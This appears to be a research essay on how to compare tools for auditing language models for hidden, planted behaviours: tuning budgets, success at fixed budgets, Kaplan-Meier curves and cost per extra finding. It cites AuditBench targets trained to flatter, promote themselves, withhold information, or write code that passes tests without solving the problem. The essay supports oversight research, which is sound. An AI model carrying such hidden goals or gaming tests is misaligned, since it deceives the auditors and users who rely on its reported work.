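Before the main runs, AuditBench tuned its tools on 12 targets, covering six behaviours with both planting methods and SFT. Full agent runs would have been too expensive for every design decision, so it tested whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. For each type of steering vector, it tried nine strengths on 20 questions and 12 targets, for a total of 2,160 answers. It compared 11 thresholds for filtering SAE features and 15 for the logit lens. It also developed several filtering stages for the SAE and oracle tools, because the raw outputs were too long and noisy for an agent to use.

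All this work happened outside the 25,000-token cap, and the researchers don't report how many hours they spent on each tool. A method that received a month of work could beat one that received an afternoon, even if the second had more potential. The headline results also include the 12 tuning targets. One of these is the model that opposed AI regulation, so the SAE's best example comes from a model the researchers had used to tune the tool. A stricter analysis would use only the eight behaviours not used in tuning, which leaves 32 targets.

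Tuning is easier to measure when an agent does it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each of three white-box tools: SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. Agents then had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One agent saw only the original conversation, while others could also make up to five tool calls. None of the tools improved the predictions, either before or after the overnight tuning.

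An experimenter could give every method, including the black-box baseline, the same number of tokens for automated tuning of this kind. Every method would use the same development targets, and the final test would use behaviours held out from all tuning. Human engineers might still do better than the automated tuner, so the experimenter should also log the engineers' hours.

### Would a second default run do as well?

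A scaffolded run can use as much compute as two default runs or more, so it is fair to ask how often the default agent would succeed with two attempts. If each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance on every target, at least one would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.355)^2 = 1 - 0.645^2 = 0.584.$$

That is 58.4%, slightly higher than the best scaffolded tool. On this calculation, the tool's advantage would come entirely from its extra compute.

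But the calculation gives an upper bound, because the agent's successes cluster on easy targets. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success on target $i$, and $\bar{p}$ the average over all targets. The average success rate for two attempts is

$$1 - (1-\bar{p})^2 - \mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

Any variation in difficulty between targets lowers the result. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 35.5% of the targets and never on the others, so a second attempt adds no successes.

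In the published counts, the default agent's success varies widely by behaviour. It found a strong concern for animal welfare that leads the model to withhold information in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. The animal-welfare figure alone lowers the upper bound to 55.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that the agent reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. If we assume "reliably" means 90% of runs, the bound drops to about 46%, below the figures for all three scaffolded tools.

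The exact answer doesn't require any new runs. If the agent succeeded in $s$ of its 16 runs on a target, the chance that a randomly chosen pair includes at least one success is

$$1 - \frac{(16-s)(15-s)}{16 \times 15}.$$

Averaging this over the 56 targets gives the success rate for two attempts. For the target that opposed AI regulation, $s$ is 1 and a pair of attempts succeeds 12.5% of the time, still far below the 50% success rate of a single run with the SAE. At a success rate of 1 in 16, the default agent would need about 11 attempts to reach 50%.

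Two attempts also produce up to 20 guesses, while each run with a tool gets only ten. To make the limits equal, the agent would have to choose ten of the 20 without knowing which was right, and would sometimes discard the correct one. The scaffolded tools therefore probably beat a second default run. They may also beat a third or fourth, depending on how many large batches the agents requested, which is one reason to publish usage logs.

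### Giving the baseline the larger budget

An experimenter can avoid some arguments about equal budgets by giving the simpler method a larger budget. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of prompts an agent may send, which it calls the interaction budget. Each prompt goes to both the fine-tuned target and the original model. Agents using the white-box method got zero or five prompts, while agents that relied on prompting got up to 50.

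The white-box method runs the original model and the fine-tuned target on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. It subtracts the original's activations from the target's and averages the difference at each position. One technique translates these averages into words. Another uses them as steering vectors while the target answers 20 unrelated prompts, which pushes the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent, based on GPT-5, receives the words and the steered answers. Agents without the method receive unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts.

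A judge model graded each agent's description of the fine-tuning on a scale from 1 to 5. For most of the 33 targets, a description had to identify the general topic to get a 2 and include specific details to get a higher grade.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Targets with an average grade of at least 2 | Targets with an average grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
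| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The white-box agents did better with a tenth of the prompts, so giving them an equal number would hardly have reversed the result. The method also needs little compute. Running two 32-billion-parameter models up to their middle layer on 50,000 tokens takes about eight seconds at the GPU rate assumed earlier. In a statistical model of the grades, access to the activation differences had the largest positive effect, and a bigger interaction budget also helped.

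The "zero prompts" count excludes queries made to the target before the agent began, when software searched for the strongest steering that kept the target's answers coherent. Another model judged these attempts. The method also needs the original model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

A stronger prompting baseline might have narrowed the gap. Fifty prompts is only half of one large batch from a scaffolded AuditBench tool, and scaffolded text completion succeeded on 87% of runs with document-trained targets that had received SFT. Twenty of the 33 targets in the Minder study were also document-trained. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different targets and grading rules. A study that compares activation differences with scaffolded text completion on the same targets would be more informative.

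### Targets that are too easy

Minder and colleagues warn that their targets may be unrealistically easy for white-box tools. If all the fine-tuning data concerns one subject, such as false facts about baking cakes, the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time, which leaves a trace even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

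This may help explain why white-box tools in AuditBench helped only on document-trained targets. Half the conversations used to train the transcript-trained targets were ordinary chats, which would probably weaken any constant trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training more directly by planting three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that the versions of each habit appeared about equally often, since a habit that appears more often is easier to find. White-box tools still worked much better on some versions than on others. Habits worked into part of the model's original training data were often among the hardest to find. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

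A target can also be too weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the Qwen3 14B models released with AuditBench, which are separate from the 56 in AuditBench's main results. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. If a target seldom shows its supposed behaviour, a larger prompting budget won't help much, and failures on it give little information about the tools. Researchers should run this check before the audits, use targets made in several ways, and report results for each separately.

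Planted behaviours may not be representative. The prompt-editing study with the overnight tuning used behaviours that nobody had planted. For instance, one model misjudged the range of a random-number function because the function's inputs had misleading names. The white-box tools that had helped in earlier auditing games gave no advantage in this study. However, the task was to predict the effect of a known edit, not to discover an unknown behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the tools would fail in an audit of a model with unplanted behaviours.

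### Describing how two models differ

SAEs can also help with the broader task of finding differences between two versions of a model when nobody has planted any. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE method with one based only on language models. Both methods started from the two models' answers to the same 1,000 user prompts.

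In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis. In the SAE method, Llama 3.3 70B processes all the answers, and Goodfire's SAE records which features are active. Gemini then turns the features with the largest differences in frequency into hypotheses.

The SAE is trained on the activations of the model that reads the text, so it works on answers from any model and needs no retraining for a new target. This removes the main obstacle to spreading the upfront time and compute over many audits. Because the method examines only the answers, it can detect only differences that appear in them.

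Kempf and colleagues also roughly equalised the number of hypotheses. The original SAE method produced ten, and they raised this to 40 to match the language-model method more closely. On new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but those from the language-model method were more abstract. For example, when a newer version of Gemini used more tables, the language-model method described the tables, while the SAE method described the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them. Neither method found one model's planted assumption that its user was female, which rarely showed in the model's answers.

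The researchers report no figures for money or compute. By a rough estimate, the SAE's reading step would take about eight GPU-minutes for 2,000 answers of at most 1,024 tokens each, processed up to layer 50 at the rate used earlier, not counting the prompts. With a ready-made SAE, the SAE method could therefore be cheap to run, with Gemini fees making up most of the remaining cost. But a team that had to train and label its own SAE would spend more money for roughly equal results.

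### Whether the results apply to human analysts

The number of tokens an agent writes doesn't reliably indicate how long a person would need for the same work. An agent can read a hundred short answers within seconds. At 128 tokens each, those answers total about 9,600 words, which a person reading 240 words a minute would finish in 40 minutes. Reading five such batches would take a human analyst more than three of the eight hours in the study proposed earlier. Scaffolded tools may therefore lose some of their advantage when people use them, unless another model summarises the results.

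People may get more out of SAE features than agents do. In one AuditBench audit, the target model wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. The SAE listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. An experienced programmer might have recognised these features as a clue, but could also have spent hours on irrelevant ones.

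A stronger agent might use the tools better than Haiku 4.5. The prompt-editing study found no benefit with the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that a better agent isn't always enough. But that study tested a different task, so it's still unknown how much a better agent would help in AuditBench.

AuditBench's rules also differ from those of a real audit. Its instructions tell the agent that the target has a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. A human auditor may be examining a harmless model and has to decide which concerns are worth reporting. Sixteen runs of one agent are a poor substitute for sixteen analysts, who have different experience and make different mistakes.

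Running agents on the same targets as people would show how well results from agents carry over to people. An experimenter could give agents the same three methods and eight targets as the analysts in the proposed study, and ask both groups for one final answer, which may be "no flaw found". If the methods rank similarly for both groups, using agents would be more reasonable for hundreds of further audits, which would be too many for a human study. With so few targets, agreement could still be luck, so a few human audits on later sets of targets would help check this.

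## Measuring success relative to cost

After the audits, the experimenter has a log of which ones succeeded, how long each took and what it cost. There are several ways to compare tools using this log, and the choice of method can change which tool comes out best.

### Success at a fixed budget

The simplest measure is the share of audits that reach a correct answer within a budget $B$, which can be in hours, tokens or dollars:

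$$\hat{p}(B) = \frac{\text{audits that succeeded within } B}{\text{all audits}}.$$

If 12 of 24 audits succeed within an eight-hour budget, the success rate for that budget is 0.50. The AuditBench success rates are also measured within a fixed budget, in this case 25,000 tokens. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests how AI agents make decisions on a budget, gives no credit for a correct answer if the agent exceeded the budget.

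This measure suits a user whose budget is close to $B$. It gives equal credit to a tool that needs ten minutes and one that needs all eight hours.

Small gaps in success rate are often indistinguishable from chance. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the smallest gap that a standard test can detect when two AI agents each attempt the same $n$ tasks once. Only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help to separate them. If there are $m$ such tasks and all of them favour the same agent, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^m$. That probability first drops below 5% at $m = 6$, so the gap must be at least $6/n$. For two tools with one run each on AuditBench's 56 targets, that would be 10.7 percentage points.

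In practice, the gap between two agents' success rates must be larger than the theoretical minimum to be detected, because each agent usually solves some tasks that the other fails. For a set of 48 programming tasks, the theoretical minimum is 12.5 points, but in simulations by Srinivasan and Menzies, an 80% chance of detection required a gap of 20.7 points.

### Time to discovery

The success-by-budget curve plots $\hat{p}(B)$ for every budget up to the cap. It is easy to draw if every unsuccessful audit runs to the cap, but some end early. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live, since some patients leave the study and others are still alive when it ends. They use survival analysis, in which such a patient's survival time is recorded as "longer than the time observed". Likewise, if an analyst reaches an eight-hour cap without an answer, the discovery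 time is longer than eight hours.

The usual method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that the flaw is still undiscovered after time $t$. At each time $t_i$ when someone finds a flaw, let $d_i$ be the number of discoveries and $r_i$ the number of audits still searching just before. Then

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{r_i}\right),$$

and the success-by-budget curve is $1 - \hat{S}(t)$.

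Suppose six analysts use the same tool, report every hour and have up to eight hours each to find a flaw. Three find it, after one, two and five hours. One falls ill after four hours, and the other two reach the eight-hour limit without finding it.

| Hour | Event | Still searching just before | Estimated chance that the flaw is undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found | 6 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| 2 | Found | 5 | 0.833 × 4/5 = 0.667 |
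| 4 | Analyst falls ill | 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | Found | 3 | 0.667 × 2/3 = 0.444 |
| 8 | Two reach the cap | 2 | 0.444 |

The estimated success rate at eight hours is therefore 56%. Counting the sick analyst as a failure would give 50%, and dropping that audit would give 60%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses the analyst's four hours of unsuccessful work and assumes that the analyst would then have had the same chance of success as the others still searching. That assumption is reasonable for an illness but wrong for an analyst who gives up because the tool is leading nowhere, in which case the experimenter should count the audit as unsuccessful up to the cap.

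The mean time up to the cap, or restricted mean survival time, is the area under $\hat{S}(t)$. For the six audits it is

$$(1 \times 1) + (1 \times 0.833) + (3 \times 0.667) + (3 \times 0.444) = 5.17 \text{ hours}.$$

This is the average discovery time when any time over eight hours is counted as eight. Averaging only the three successes would give 2.67 hours, which makes the tool look about twice as fast as it was.

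The mean time to find a flaw can hide a difference in success rates. Suppose a study caps each search at eight hours and counts a failure as eight hours. A tool that finds half the flaws immediately and never finds the rest then has a mean of four hours, the same as a tool that finds every flaw after exactly four hours. A study should therefore report the success rate at the cap alongside the mean.

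Software researchers already use these methods to compare fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding other programs many unusual inputs. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark of known bugs, repeats each fuzzer's run ten times, with caps of 24 hours and seven days, and applies the Kaplan-Meier estimate because some runs never find the bug. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) reports the mean time up to a 72-hour cap for each bug, with a confidence interval, and separately marks the bugs that a fuzzer never found. It compares fuzzers with the log-rank test, which checks whether one made more discoveries than expected if both had the same survival curve. A study with investigator agents could use the same methods for each target model.

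A curve from eight-hour audits may not show how people would do with a shorter limit. Someone with eight hours might spend the first two reading transcripts, while someone with only two would have to start guessing sooner. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) makes a related point about coding agents, calling the field's tables of cost and accuracy observational because nobody had assigned the budgets at random. Its own experiment separately randomizes whether a spending cap applies and whether the agent knows about it. An audit study could give a few randomly chosen analysts a two-hour limit and compare their answers with the reports everyone else gives after two hours.

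### The best result for each tuning budget

The budget on the horizontal axis can also be the effort spent tuning a tool before the audits. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a curve of this kind for machine learning, where researchers commonly train many versions of a model and report only the best. Their curve shows the best score a team could expect after trying $k$ randomly chosen settings:

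$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \sum_v v\left(P(V \le v)^k - P(V < v)^k\right).$$

Here $v$ runs over the scores observed, and $P$ is the share of tried settings with a score in the stated range. Suppose that a team tries four settings of an SAE tool on development targets and gets success rates of 20%, 30%, 30% and 60%. Reporting only the 60% hides how much the team had to search for it. With one try the expected result is the average, 35%. With two it is

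$$20 \times \tfrac{1}{16} + 30 \times \tfrac{8}{16} + 60 \times \tfrac{7}{16} = 42.5\%.$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. In the example, the bias arises because the formula allows the same setting to come up twice, which wastes a try. The best result averages 45% over the six pairs of different settings.

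Dodge and colleagues used the curve to compare two sentiment classifiers, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten settings, and a neural network did better with larger budgets. They also estimated that matching one published result would take about 18 GPU-days of searching, which the original paper had not reported.

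The formula assumes that the team picks settings at random. An engineer who learns from each attempt may improve faster than the curve predicts.

### Discoveries per hour

If a system has many separate flaws, an obvious measure of success is the number of discoveries per hour. This measure also works for single flaws. The six analysts made three discoveries in 28 hours, or 0.11 per hour.

Software security researchers have compared testing methods this way. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, tested medical records systems with four methods. Three were kinds of penetration testing, in which the tester attacks the running program. A person can follow written test cases (systematic) or improvise (exploratory), or software can run the attacks automatically. The fourth method, static analysis, uses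 software to scan the source code for suspicious patterns. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a larger records system, with teams of graduate students.

| Vulnerabilities found per hour | OpenEMR (Austin and colleagues) | Tolven (Austin and colleagues) | PatientOS (Austin and colleagues) | OpenMRS (Elder and colleagues) |
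|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory manual testing | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual testing | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Automated penetration testing | 71.00 | 22.00 | Not applicable | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 32.40 | 2.78 | 11.15 | 1.17 |

Automated penetration testing was the fastest method in the first study and the slowest in the second. Part of the reason may be that the rate in the first study includes only the time spent reviewing possible vulnerabilities. Leaving out the time spent setting up the tools favours automated methods.

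Elder and colleagues suspect that the studies also counted discoveries differently. Austin and colleagues seem to have used "alert" and "vulnerability" interchangeably. In Elder and colleagues' study, automated penetration tools raised 34 correct alerts for each distinct vulnerability, while static analysis raised 1.12. Counting alerts instead of vulnerabilities would raise the penetration tools' rate from 0.55 to about 19.

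Results also depended on who used the tools. When Elder and colleagues ran the static analysis tools themselves, they estimated that they found 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour, compared with 1.17 for the students. An average over students may therefore be a poor measure of what an expert can do with a tool, and the same may be true for SAEs.

Counting discoveries per hour also gives every discovery equal weight. In OpenMRS, static analysis found 823 vulnerabilities and exploratory testing found 185, but exploratory testing found more severe ones (165, compared with 142). Other methods found only one of static analysis's 823 vulnerabilities, so a team that chose only the "fastest" method would have missed whole classes of problem.

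The measure also rewards stopping early. A tool that finds one easy flaw in 15 minutes and nothing afterwards scores four flaws an hour if testing stops there, while a tool that finds five flaws in ten hours scores 0.5. Very short times can produce absurdly high rates. One student team reported 32 minutes of work on static analysis when the next fastest took 7.5 hours, and Elder and colleagues removed such outliers before calculating the averages.

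### What each extra success costs

Health economists usually compare a new treatment with the existing one by dividing the extra cost by the extra benefit. For two audit tools, where A costs more and finds more, the incremental cost per extra success is

$$\frac{\text{cost}_A - \text{cost}_B}{\text{successes}_A - \text{successes}_B}.$$

In the earlier example, the SAE costs $20,000 upfront, each audit costs $1,000 with either method, and the success rates are 0.60 with the SAE and 0.45 with probing. Over 60 audits, the SAE costs $80,000 in total and finds 36 flaws, while probing costs $60,000 and finds 27. The nine extra flaws cost $20,000, or $2,222 each. Over 14 audits, the SAE finds only 2.1 extra flaws on average, at $9,524 each.

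The result depends on what the SAE replaces. Suppose semantic search of the training data costs $2,000 to set up and raises the success rate of probing to 0.55.

| Method | Cost of 60 audits | Flaws found | Cost per extra flaw, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | $60,000 | 27 | |
| Probing with semantic search | $62,000 | 33 | $333 |
| Probing with the SAE | $80,000 | 36 | $6,000 |

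The SAE finds nine more flaws than plain probing, at an extra cost of $2,222 each. Semantic search finds six of those nine for $2,000, so compared with semantic search, the SAE finds three more flaws for an extra $18,000, or $6,000 each. A published cost per extra success is misleading if the study left out a good inexpensive alternative.

A negative figure is ambiguous because it can mean either that A costs less and finds more or that A costs more and finds less. The experimenter should then report the differences in cost and success separately.

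### Net benefit

To decide whether $6,000 is a good price for an extra flaw, a team has to know what finding one is worth. Let $v$ be that value. Over $n$ audits, a tool with upfront cost $F$, per-audit cost $c$ and success rate $p$ has a net benefit of

$$n(vp - c) - F.$$

If a finding is worth $10,000, each audit with the SAE brings in $6,000 on average and costs $1,000, for a net gain of $5,000. Each audit with plain probing nets $3,500. The SAE therefore nets $1,500 more per audit and recovers its $20,000 fixed cost by the 14th audit. Under the cost per success calculated earlier, it needed 60 audits to break even with probing.

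| After 14 audits | SAE | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $34,000 | $14,000 |
| Flaws found, on average | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Cost per success | $4,048 | $2,222 |
| Value of the findings | $84,000 | $63,000 |
| Net benefit | $50,000 | $49,000 |

At this point the SAE costs nearly twice as much per success as probing but is still the better choice. The two measures rank the tools differently because cost per success leaves out the value of the flaws a tool misses. Probing misses 2.1 flaws that the SAE would have found, worth $21,000 in total, but its cost per success would be the same if they were worth nothing.

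Requiring equal cost per success can be far too strict. At 60 audits, each extra flaw found with the SAE costs $2,222, the same as the average flaw found with probing. Under this rule, a team would therefore refuse to pay more for an extra finding than for an average one. But a team that values each finding at $10,000 should be willing to pay up to that much for one more.

Cost per success is the right measure when the user can keep trying until something works. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare language models on problems such as mathematics questions, assuming that attempts are independent. Every method that can solve the problem eventually gives the same answer, so only the cost differs. If a model can never solve it, the cost is infinite, and the paper includes a human expert as the fallback. In an audit, however, the team may not realise that an attempt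 has failed, in which case the missed flaw stays in the model and the team loses the value of finding it.

#### False alarms and the value of a finding

The formula above ignores the cost of wrong answers. If a tool raises a false alarm in a share $q$ of audits and each costs $w$ dollars to investigate, the net benefit becomes $n(vp - wq - c) - F$. Suppose the SAE's false alarm rate is 10 percentage points higher than probing's, and each false alarm costs $5,000. The SAE's advantage falls from $1,500 to $1,000 per audit, and it needs 20 audits to break even instead of 14.

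Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a similar formula to choose language models. They add up the costs of running a model, waiting for its answer and making an error, then choose the model with the lowest total. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models (which write out long chains of thought before answering) became the better choice once an error cost more than one cent. When waiting was priced at $10 a minute, an error had to cost more than $10 for reasoning models to be the better choice.

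Their estimate for medical diagnosis shows how one might set such a price. They take $500,000 as the average cost of a malpractice suit and calculate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives $333 per error. This is the price to a doctor's employer or insurer, since it leaves out harm to patients who never sue. The value of finding a flaw in an audit also depends on whose losses are counted. If an undiscovered flaw has a 5% chance of causing an incident that costs the developer $200,000, finding it is worth $10,000 to the developer but could be worth much more to the public.

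### The Pareto frontier

Some comparisons don't require putting a price on each flaw found. A tool is on the Pareto frontier if every tool that finds more flaws costs more, and every tool that costs less finds fewer. Probing, semantic search and the SAE in the 60-audit example are all on the frontier. A fourth tool that cost $70,000 and found 30 flaws would not be, because semantic search finds 33 for $62,000. Semantic search would be the better choice however much a finding is worth. But as Zellinger and Thomson point out, the frontier gives no basis for choosing between an inexpensive tool that makes more errors and an accurate one that costs more.

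In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should measure agents' accuracy relative to cost, because anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. They tested elaborate coding agents against simple baselines on 164 programming problems. One baseline called GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, raising the randomness slightly each time. No elaborate agent was significantly more accurate than this baseline, and one cost over 50 times as much.

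They also separated upfront costs from running costs. In a question-answering task, a one-time paid search for shorter prompts cut the running cost by 53% for one model and 41% for another. The search paid for itself after 1,350 tasks. Accuracy hardly changed, so the options could be compared on cost alone, without putting a value on extra successes.

Their successor project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), applied the method on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of a given benchmark, and the most expensive model was on the frontier of only one. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of three benchmarks when the project measured tokens, but only one when it measured dollars. Prices also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell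 by 80% after its release, so it is worth reporting tokens as well as dollars.

Srinivasan and Menzies reanalysed these runs and found that in 27 of 35 steps from one agent on a frontier to the next more expensive one, there wasn't enough data to establish that accuracy had improved. On the software benchmark, the leader cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than an agent that cost $34.16, but with only 48 tasks, even that difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The leader may still be better, but a buyer needs more evidence before paying five times as much for it.

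Some of the costs were wrong, too. One published figure was $489.29, but the cost calculated from the token logs was $41.76, apparently because some reused text had been counted twice. Leaving out hard tasks also distorted costs. The hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt, against $2.59 for medium ones, so an estimate from the medium tasks alone was about 20% too low. Hard audits are also likely to be expensive, because unsuccessful analysts work until they reach the cap.

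In both projects, Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a convex curve, reasoning that a user can mix two agents and get a result in between. This doesn't work for tools with an upfront cost, because a team that mixes them pays both upfront costs. A team that used the SAE for 30 audits and semantic search for the other 30 would spend $82,000 and find 34.5 flaws on average, which is more money and fewer flaws than if it had used the SAE for all 60.

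#### The cost of the comparison itself

Finding the best tool also takes money. Running one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). The human study proposed earlier would cost about $102,000, five times as much as the SAE it would assess, so only a funder or a group of many users could justify it.

Srinivasan and Menzies tested an inexpensive alternative called successive halving, which gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half, and gives the rest more. In a replay of the software benchmark, it usually found an affordable agent that was indistinguishable from the best on the full data, for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. That figure applies when the evaluator knows each task's cost in advance, and the advantage shrank otherwise. For audit tools, a first round with AI agents could eliminate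 weak candidates before human analysts take part, if agents and analysts get similar results from the tools.

### When nobody knows what a finding is worth

Most published studies serve readers who would value a finding differently, and some readers have no figure at all. Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best choice for a range of prices, since it often stays the same over a wide range. For audits, the most useful result to report is the value at which the choice changes:

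$$v^{*} = \frac{F_A/n + c_A - c_B}{p_A - p_B}.$$

This is for a tool A that has an upfront cost and finds more than a tool B without one. It equals the incremental cost per extra success, so readers only have to judge whether a finding is worth more or less than that amount. They should also consider not auditing at all, which is the best choice if neither tool's findings cover its costs. For the SAE and plain probing, this gives:

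| Number of audits | Don't audit if a finding is worth less than | Use probing if it is worth | Use the SAE if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,222 | $2,222 to $13,333 | $13,333 |
| 20 | $2,222 | $2,222 to $6,667 | $6,667 |
| 60 | $2,222 | No value | $2,222 |
| 200 | $1,833 | No value | $1,833 |

For a reader with 20 audits to do, the SAE is the better choice whether preventing a failure is worth $50,000 or $5 million, so a rough estimate is enough. Someone who thinks the figure is between $3,000 and $10,000 has to estimate it more carefully.

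The thresholds should also be reported as ranges, because the success rates are uncertain. With 24 audits of flawed models per tool, as in the proposed human study, an observed gap of 0.15 would have a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.42. At a gap of 0.42, the SAE would be worthwhile for 20 audits if a finding were worth more than about $2,400. At a gap of −0.12, it would find fewer flaws than probing, so it would not be worth buying however much a finding were worth. A study with this result should report the total costs, the success-by-budget curves and the range of thresholds, without recommending either tool.

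## How the size of the budget can reverse a ranking

A success rate holds only for the budget at which researchers measured it. If one tool finds easy flaws quickly and another finds a wider range of flaws slowly, the first may rank higher in a short study and the second in a long one, and each ranking can be right for its budget.

### Two invented curves

Suppose that an analyst who relies on behavioural probing finds the flaw within $t$ hours with probability

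$$P(t) = 0.5\left(1 - e^{-t/2}\right).$$

Most of these successes come in the first few hours. The curve then levels off at 50%, because half of the flaws never show up in the conversations that analysts think of trying. An analyst with an SAE spends four hours setting it up and after that succeeds with probability

$$S(t) = 0.8\left(1 - e^{-(t-4)/8}\right).$$

This curve rises more slowly, but towards 80%.

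| Hours per audit | Probing | SAE | SAE with 12 more hours of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Probing would rank above the SAE in a study with an eight-hour cap but below it in one with a 24-hour cap, because the curves cross just before 12 hours.

The last column charges each audit for 12 more hours of preparation. This could be a tenth of the 120 hours that a team spent training and labelling an SAE for ten audits. Probing has levelled off by the time the curves cross, so the crossing comes at about

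$$t^{*} = s + 8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.8-0.5} = s + 7.8 \text{ hours},$$

where $s$ is the number of preparation hours charged to each audit. Every extra hour of preparation delays the crossing by an hour. With $s = 16$ it comes at about 24 hours, and the SAE's clear win under the 24-hour cap becomes a tie.

The ranking on a measure that also rewards speed depends on the cap too. If the only overhead counted is the four hours of set-up, the mean time to find a flaw, capped at 24 hours, is 13.0 hours for probing and 13.9 hours for the SAE, even though the SAE finds far more flaws within 24 hours. Probing keeps the lower mean until the cap reaches about 27.5 hours.

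### People and AI agents under different time limits

Neither Anthropic's 2025 auditing game nor AuditBench measured a full crossing of this kind. The game had too few teams to draw curves from, and AuditBench used a single token cap. Researchers have measured reversals in other kinds of work, though.

*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning attempted the same task for four of the papers. OpenAI's model o1 worked for 36 hours, and the researchers graded its work at five points. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still absorbing the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours.

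The timing of that crossing depends partly on how the researchers scored attempts and counted hours. The human score was the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's score was an average over three runs. Using o1's best run would probably have delayed the crossing. The human hours included time when experiments ran unattended, and excluding that time would have made the crossing earlier.

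The same pattern had already appeared in RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of research engineering tasks by the evaluation organisation METR. Agents scored higher than human experts at short time limits and lower at long ones. METR later reused six of the tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The human experts had eight hours per task, and METR set the pass mark for agents at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If the experts had stopped after two hours, the pass mark would presumably have been lower and more agents would have passed.

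Some more recent agents keep improving after the first hour. *AREX-2* (2026), a report by the agent's developers, describes a test that allowed five hours for each of 188 programming problems. AREX-2 didn't have the highest score at the start, but it reached 54.4 after one hour and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving at 44.7 after two hours. The test recorded the best score so far, which can't fall, so AREX-2 must have taken the lead within the first hour. Any cap between one and five hours would therefore have produced the same winner, though with a different lead.

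A longer time limit can also remove a difference. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) ran one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 50 circuit-design tasks with five harnesses, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Success rates ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours and from 80% to 86% after six, when only three tasks separated the best harness from the worst. The six-hour result would be little help in choosing a harness for two-hour jobs.

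Agents also differ in whether they use the extra time. When the same study varied how much reasoning the model did, the two highest settings gained 10 and 6 percentage points after the second hour, and the three lower settings gained nothing. At the lowest setting, every run that had not succeeded after six hours made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. Raising the time cap in an audit study would likewise not help an agent that submits its guesses early.

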